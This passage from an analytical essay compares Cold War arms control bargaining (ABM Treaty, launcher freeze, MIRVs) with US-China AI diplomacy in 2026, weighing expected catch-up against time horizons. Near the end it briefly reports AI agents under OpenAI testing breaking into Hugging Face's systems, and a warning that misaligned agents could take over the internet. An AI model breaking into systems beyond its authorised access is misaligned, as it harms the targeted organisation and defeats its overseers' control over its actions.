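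The Soviet Union was ahead in one area, missile defence. By 1966 it had begun to deploy an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow to shoot down incoming warheads, while the American system was still in development. A Soviet diplomat's recollections, published by PIR Center (2024), describe a lunch in January 1964 at which William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, suggested that both countries renounce large ABM systems. Soviet leaders opposed the idea because they considered defence moral and offence immoral.

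In June 1967 Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro in New Jersey. McNamara thought missile defences would speed up the arms race because each side would build more missiles to get past them. Kosygin said he was shocked by a speech in which McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones (Read, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*). Johnson replied that he wanted to discuss offensive weapons as well, but the Soviet side was not convinced. In a letter from Moscow that August, an American diplomat wrote that Kosygin still thought the United States wanted to limit only missile defences (National Security Archive, 1967). The diplomat assured Washington that "We were not trying to freeze an advantage", and wondered whether China explained the Soviet reluctance.

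A limit on ABMs alone would have restricted the weapon in which the Soviet Union led and left the American lead in missiles untouched. Resisting such a limit therefore made sense for a state that was behind, even if Kosygin sincerely believed that defence was moral. The National Security Archive (2021) describes both superpowers as unwilling to accept inferiority and eager for an advantage.

Two things changed over the next five years. The Soviet Union roughly matched the United States in land-based long-range missiles by about 1970, and the United States announced its own ABM system in September 1967, so the Soviet Union had to worry about a race in defensive technology against a richer rival. An American broadcast from 1968, republished as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), argued that Soviet leaders had agreed to negotiate only because they thought they had reached parity. This was a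 journalist's inference, but it matched what many American advocates of arms control believed.

In 1967 Washington pressed for limits on missile defences and Moscow resisted. By the end of 1970 Moscow was proposing an agreement on ABMs alone, while Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles at the same time. According to the National Security Archive, President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had at first wanted a limited defence system that could stop accidental or small attacks, including ones from China.

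The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each and had no end date. It banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air or in space. The treaty removed the danger that American technology would make Soviet missiles much less effective. Fear of falling further behind is a good explanation for the Soviet signature, although the same diplomat recalled that American arguments changed Soviet minds. Cost was another reason to sign.

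An interim agreement, signed on the same day, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, both on land (about 1,600 to 1,054) and on submarines. But it did not limit how many warheads a missile carried. The United States had been deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) since 1970, while the Soviet Union did not test its first MIRVs until 1973.

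The Soviet Union therefore accepted a freeze where it had caught up but not where it was behind. Earlier, each side had proposed a MIRV ban that protected its own position. In 1970 the United States offered to ban testing and deployment but demanded on-site inspections, which it knew the Soviet Union disliked. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but still allow testing, which would have let it learn what the Americans already knew. Neither accepted the other's terms. Soviet MIRVs entered service from 1975, and by the end of the decade American officials worried that large Soviet missiles with many warheads could destroy American missiles in a first strike. A limit on AI chips that left algorithm research unrestricted could similarly shift the rivalry to algorithms.

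The agreements are weak evidence of either side's patience. The treaty had no end date, which might suggest a long horizon, but either side could withdraw with six months' notice. Nixon had a short-term reason to want a success that spring because he faced an election in November 1972, but Soviet leaders signed at the same time without facing one.

Better monitoring is another reason an agreement became possible in 1972 and not in 1964. By 1972, spy satellites could count missile silos and ABM sites, so the Soviet Union did not have to admit inspectors. Fearon argues that the main obstacle in the talks was then bargaining over the number and placement of ABM systems and which missiles to count, rather than fear of cheating. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, which was unrelated to the missile gap, also delayed the start of the talks by more than a year.

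### How the cases score

The table scores each decision on three questions. A "yes" means that the evidence favours the explanation, not that it excludes all others.

| Decision | Does expected catch-up explain the timing? | Did fear of falling further behind lead to a signature? | Can time horizon be separated from other causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union refuses the Baruch Plan, 1946 | Partly: it expected a bomb, but might have refused anyway | No signature | No: fear of attack predicts the same choices |
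| United States holds out, 1950s | Yes: Dulles expected the Soviet Union to tire first | No agreement | No: poor monitoring also predicts delay |
| China refuses the partial test ban, 1963 | Yes: it tested 14 months later | No signature | No |
| China signs the comprehensive ban, 1996 | Yes: it finished its tests first, though far from parity | Little sign of it | No: the talks had their own deadline |
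| Japan accepts 60 percent, 1922 | Yes: it did not expect to catch up | Yes, the clearest case | Partly: the two Katōs differed, but so did their jobs |
| Japan leaves the naval treaties, 1934–36 | Partly: factional politics explains as much | No signature | No |
| Soviet Union signs the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes: it waited for near parity in missiles | Probably | No |
| Soviet Union signs the launcher freeze, 1972 | Yes: it had caught up in launchers and kept MIRVs free | Little sign of it | No |

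Expected catch-up fits these cases better than time horizon does, partly because it is easier to observe. Historians can compare the date of a refusal with the date of a first test, but no document records Stalin's discount rate. A blank in the last column means that historians cannot measure the effect of patience from these cases, though the effect could still be large.

The record is also selective. Fear of cheating can keep talks from starting, as Fearon acknowledges, and so can expected catch-up. A leading state that knows its rival would refuse a limit may not propose one, leaving no refusal on record. Washington made a formal offer in 1946 partly because a public refusal would embarrass Moscow. In other years, a lagging state's confidence that it would catch up may have prevented limits that officials discussed only in private or never wrote down.

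If the record leaves out refusals, lagging states will look more willing to sign than they are. Famous cases may also exaggerate how well the theory works, because a state that signs just after its last test makes a better story than one that signs for no obvious reason. Fearon proposes following a whole area of policy over time, including the years without talks. That approach works for the 1950s, when Dulles's memo explains why there was no deal. A fair test of expected catch-up would need similar evidence from many years without talks, especially from lagging states that could have proposed a limit but did not.

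## The United States and China: beliefs about the gap and about time

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI since 2024, but neither government has publicly offered the other a pause, a cap or a ratio. In 2026 they argued over a company executive's essay and announced a few agreements, none of which limits the speed of development. Their statements are good evidence of each side's public position on the gap, but much weaker evidence of how far into the future either government looks.

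### The American position

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including to training pipelines. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they develop AI, with government help where the law made that difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and only this step involved China. Amodei thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

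The extra time for safety work was to come "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing the lead. The size of the lead would therefore determine how much time there was for safety work.

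Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. The November essay is mostly about American legislation, but Amodei still wanted to coordinate with China on safety and keep export controls unchanged. Meanwhile, Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, as Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. A company can delay that long without losing its lead when its Chinese rivals are several months behind.

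The government's objections were different. On 8 September Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. On 13 September Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said losing that lead would threaten national security. Qi reports that two days later Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge and that companies could regulate themselves.

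Bessent's objection would no longer apply if China signed a limit that inspectors could check. The Center for American Progress makes a similar point, but says Chinese cooperation might not persuade Washington. Trump's objection would still apply, because a state that expects a lasting benefit from winning may want to keep racing even after its rival has stopped.

Neither objection has much bearing on ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules under discussion would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. Under those rules, an American company that could otherwise train a model ten times larger than China's best could still train one about 9.8 times larger.

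Anthropic has also told Washington that the gap depends largely on American policy. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate in December that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic later said America's task was now largely to avoid squandering its advantage.

### The Chinese reply

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. Guo called for open and inclusive development, and did not say whether China would ever slow down.

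Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times were blunter. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that Washington fears China would catch up faster if America slowed, and that AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages". Li Yong, a trade researcher, told Qi that talk of runaway AI gave companies a face-saving excuse, because their huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down. The newspaper chooses whom to quote, so these remarks are better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send than of what its leaders privately expect.

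Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, gave a different reason to carry on. He said that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks American ones report and should build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). A few days later, China Daily published an opinion piece titled *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026).

Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, gave the most direct refusal. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks the next day, and Faisal relays them. Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their design parameters or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University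 was more cautious and warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed its limits.

Beijing also sees risks in AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security published an essay in September on six risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime. That month China also issued the third edition of its AI safety framework, which covers recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that upgrades itself. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026). The November article in *Qiushi* on human survival likewise raised the danger without asking anyone to slow down.

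Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as China's conditions for talks. CCTV asked both sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and asked Washington to show that any rules would bind American companies equally. It also raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Center for American Progress, which describes the post, warns against reading too much into it. But Gao's exception for systems that change their own objectives also suggests a preference for limits on particular dangerous abilities over limits on speed.

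### What the two governments agreed

The September agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. The American account is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese account is in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described a further understanding the next day.

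| Date in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange in November, and a channel for incidents |
| 19 November | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
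| 20 November | Humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI | No written account |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, so the American title does not show that the two governments are discussing machines far more capable than people. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

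The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting have less in common. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) notes that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

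Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

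Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that a human, not an AI, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Before the May 2026 summit, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that nuclear weapons were probably the only case in which both governments would give up the military advantages of AI. The Shenzhen understanding would prove that wrong if it is real, but nobody has published any terms.

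### How well the theory fits

A lagging state that expects to catch up soon should refuse a freeze, accept agreements that do not affect the gap, and suspect the leading state's motives if that state proposes a slowdown. China did all three. Amodei's proposal was also less attractive to China than a plain freeze. It kept the export controls, which some analysts already regard as a slowdown that America forces on China, and it aimed to keep America's lead as large as possible.

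This evidence is weaker than it looks. Amodei runs a company, and China gave up nothing by dismissing a proposal that the American government had also rejected. Chinese experts' public confidence is also hard to interpret, because a lagging state that privately expected never to catch up would have good reason to sound confident. Any state would want rules to bind its rival equally, whatever its prospects.

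The American side fits less well. A state that fears losing its lead should favor a limit that freezes the gap, and Amodei's proposal partly follows that logic. Johnson had the same fear but drew the opposite conclusion, probably because he imagined America stopping alone.

Xu's remark suggests that the states' positions in the race also affect how much danger they see. In the earlier illustration, a patient lagging state that thinks racing is safe and expects parity in two years wants a share of 0.43. A leading state that also expects parity in two years but sees a 2 percent yearly danger of catastrophe would concede up to 0.66. A deal is therefore possible even if only the leading state is afraid, but that state would have to concede at least 0.43. Under Amodei's plan, the less frightened state would have to settle for the smaller share.

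The companies' behaviour in late 2026 slightly resembles the world that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the frontrunner slows down and the laggard races. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had slowed some internal work, while Xu and Gao urged Chinese developers on. But the slowdowns were small, and no government ordered them. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can use American work on alignment and security. If so, they benefit from American caution without signing an agreement.

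### Whether a wider lead would bring China to sign

McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, thinks China will not accept an effective limit while it believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for breaking a deal. He cites the only formal AI dialogue of the Biden years, in 2024, to which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He wants Washington to close the loopholes in those controls, including smuggling, remote access to American chips, and Chinese factories' use of American chipmaking tools. He thinks this would extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24 months. Beijing, facing a wide and growing gap, would then see even modest limits on American AI as a gain, and would keep its side of the deal for fear that superior American systems would catch it cheating.

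The bargaining model gives this argument some support. In the earlier example of mutual optimism, no division satisfied both a leading state that expected to stay ahead for good and a lagging state that expected parity in two years. If pressure convinced the lagging state that parity was 20 years away, the smallest share it would accept would fall from 0.43 to 0.35, and the two could barely reach an agreement. Pressure helps here because it corrects the lagging state's optimism. If pressure instead moved both states' estimates from two years to 20, the division would shift in the leading state's favour, but the room for agreement would not grow.

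The timing is a more serious problem. Even if China made no progress, its lag would grow by only one month per month, so going from eight months to 18 would take at least ten months, and reaching 24 would take at least 16. If controls cut China's pace to half of America's, it would take 20 to 32 months. A campaign that began in May 2026 would then reach its goal between early 2028 and early 2029. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. On that timeline, the limit would come after the danger it was supposed to prevent. McGuire could reply that no good agreement is available sooner.

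It is also unclear whether controls could slow China that much, because cutting the lagging state's own research barely lengthens its lag in Gan's model. Meeting McGuire's target would probably require stopping much of the copying as well. He counts distillation as one way China gets American technology, but distillation is harder to control than chip shipments.

McGuire's prediction that China would comply is the most doubtful part. An unequal limit leaves the lagging state with more to gain by cheating, as the earlier calculations with Gan's payoffs showed, so compliance would depend on very good detection. The commitment problem would get worse too, because a United States two years ahead would have less reason to honour its side. Japan's signature in 1922 supports McGuire, since Japan did not expect to catch up. But Japan also won a freeze on Pacific fortifications, and it left the treaties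 once opponents of the ratio controlled its navy.

McGuire describes two other routes and rejects both. Washington could loosen its controls, let China catch up and hope that China kept its promises. Or it could wait for a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Within a year of that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Hotline Agreement and the partial test ban.

Something like the last route may already have happened on a small scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. About two months later, Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident hotline, but not on any limit on AI development. The governments had been considering a dialogue since before the May summit, so the attack may only have added urgency.

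### Whether pressure hardens China's refusal

Others think pressure makes China less willing to sign an agreement. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), by Edemilson Paraná, describes a technological security dilemma. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and the resulting Chinese advances convince Washington that it needs more restrictions. This escalation can happen even if neither government wants it. Beijing Review is a Chinese state magazine and the argument suits Beijing, but it could still be right.

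Charlie Andrade's student essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) applies William Norris's theory that economic pressure works only if the target needs the trade more than the state applying the pressure, cannot buy the same thing elsewhere, and is able to accept the concession. Andrade thinks chip controls fail the last condition because they asked China to choose between indefinite American dominance and self-sufficiency, and no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential. The News International reports that Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, similarly described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing does not want to jeopardise.

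According to Andrade, self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing has been a national goal in China since 2020, before the Biden administration imposed controls on chips, so the controls may have strengthened that goal but did not create it. Pressure also did not prevent modest agreements in 2026. China endorsed human control of AI in Shenzhen shortly after Washington tightened its rules on chips.

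The two views may describe different periods. Controls could hold China back for several years while building up the industry that later lets it catch up. Beijing's response would then depend on its patience. Suppose racing is safe and the lagging state would reach parity after ten years on average without controls. With controls, it has no chance of parity for five years, but its own chip industry then brings parity after two more years on average. The table shows its reservation share, using the same values as before.

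| Yearly discount rate | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 50 percent | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Under controls, the impatient state needs slightly less in return for accepting limits, and the patient state needs slightly more. The differences are small and depend on invented dates, but their direction matters for policy because maximum pressure is better suited to a rival that cares mostly about the next few years. Americans who favour maximum pressure and also say that China plans for decades should explain how the two views fit together.

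### Whether Beijing believes in superintelligence

All of this assumes that the Chinese government sees AI as a race that somebody can win. Several of the specialists Thompson interviewed doubt that it does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Xi sees AI as a way to improve many industries at once, which is the idea behind the government's "AI+" plan. Sheehan said China's political leadership does not share the American tendency to fit every new result into a story about approaching AGI. He also doubted that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and said that nuclear specialists find the idea hard to accept.

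Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers usually expect human-level AI to emerge through robots working in the physical world rather than from a sudden explosion driven by software. She suggests that each country imagines a future suited to what it already has, factories in China and chips in the United States.

If Beijing does not believe in superintelligence, neither its time horizon nor its expected catch-up explains much about its refusal. It would see a burdensome limit and no danger to justify it. McGuire's strategy would also have little effect, because a wider American lead would not frighten a government that did not think the lead decisive. But a government that thought superintelligence impossible would lose nothing by agreeing not to build it. Doubt can therefore explain why China refuses to slow AI in general, but not why it would refuse a narrow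 ban on superintelligence. Nobody seems to have tested this with a formal offer.

Chinese companies are less sceptical. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the company was devoted to building AGI. Chorzempa thinks Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier.

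China's government also seems less sceptical than it was. Its safety framework now covers self-improving AI, and the Hong Kong panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with it. Doubt therefore explains China's position in December less well than it would have two years earlier. But a government can fear losing control of AI without believing that the winner of a race would dominate the world. That combination should make a government more willing to sign a limit, but so far it has not made China more willing.

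### What each government's time horizon might be

Trump's term ends in January 2029, about 26 months after the Shenzhen meeting, and the constitution does not let him run again. If AI advances as fast as Amodei expects, much of the danger would arrive while Trump is still in office, so caring only about his own term would not be a reason to ignore it. The News International reports that he dismissed extinction fears as a "hoax", which is a simpler explanation for his lack of interest in a pause. The end of his term may matter more to Beijing, which has to guess whether the next president would keep a limit.

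Xi has led the Communist Party since 2012 and faces no term limit as president. He is 73, so he could reasonably expect to be in power for some years but not to see a policy's results in 2060. China's current Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI one of its main development strategies, and local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent. These investments in factories and services should bring returns within years. A patient government that expects AI to spread slowly might make them, and so might an impatient one that wants growth soon.

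Decisions about chips are better evidence because they involve giving something up. When Beijing held back imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, it seemed to accept slower progress now in return for a stronger chip industry later, as a patient state would. Washington made the opposite trade when it approved the sales, taking revenue now at some risk to its lead.

Each decision has another explanation. Beijing may have distrusted American chips or wanted a better bargain, and some Americans favour selling chips because it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Washington's policy also changes quickly, as the new restrictions just before Shenzhen showed.
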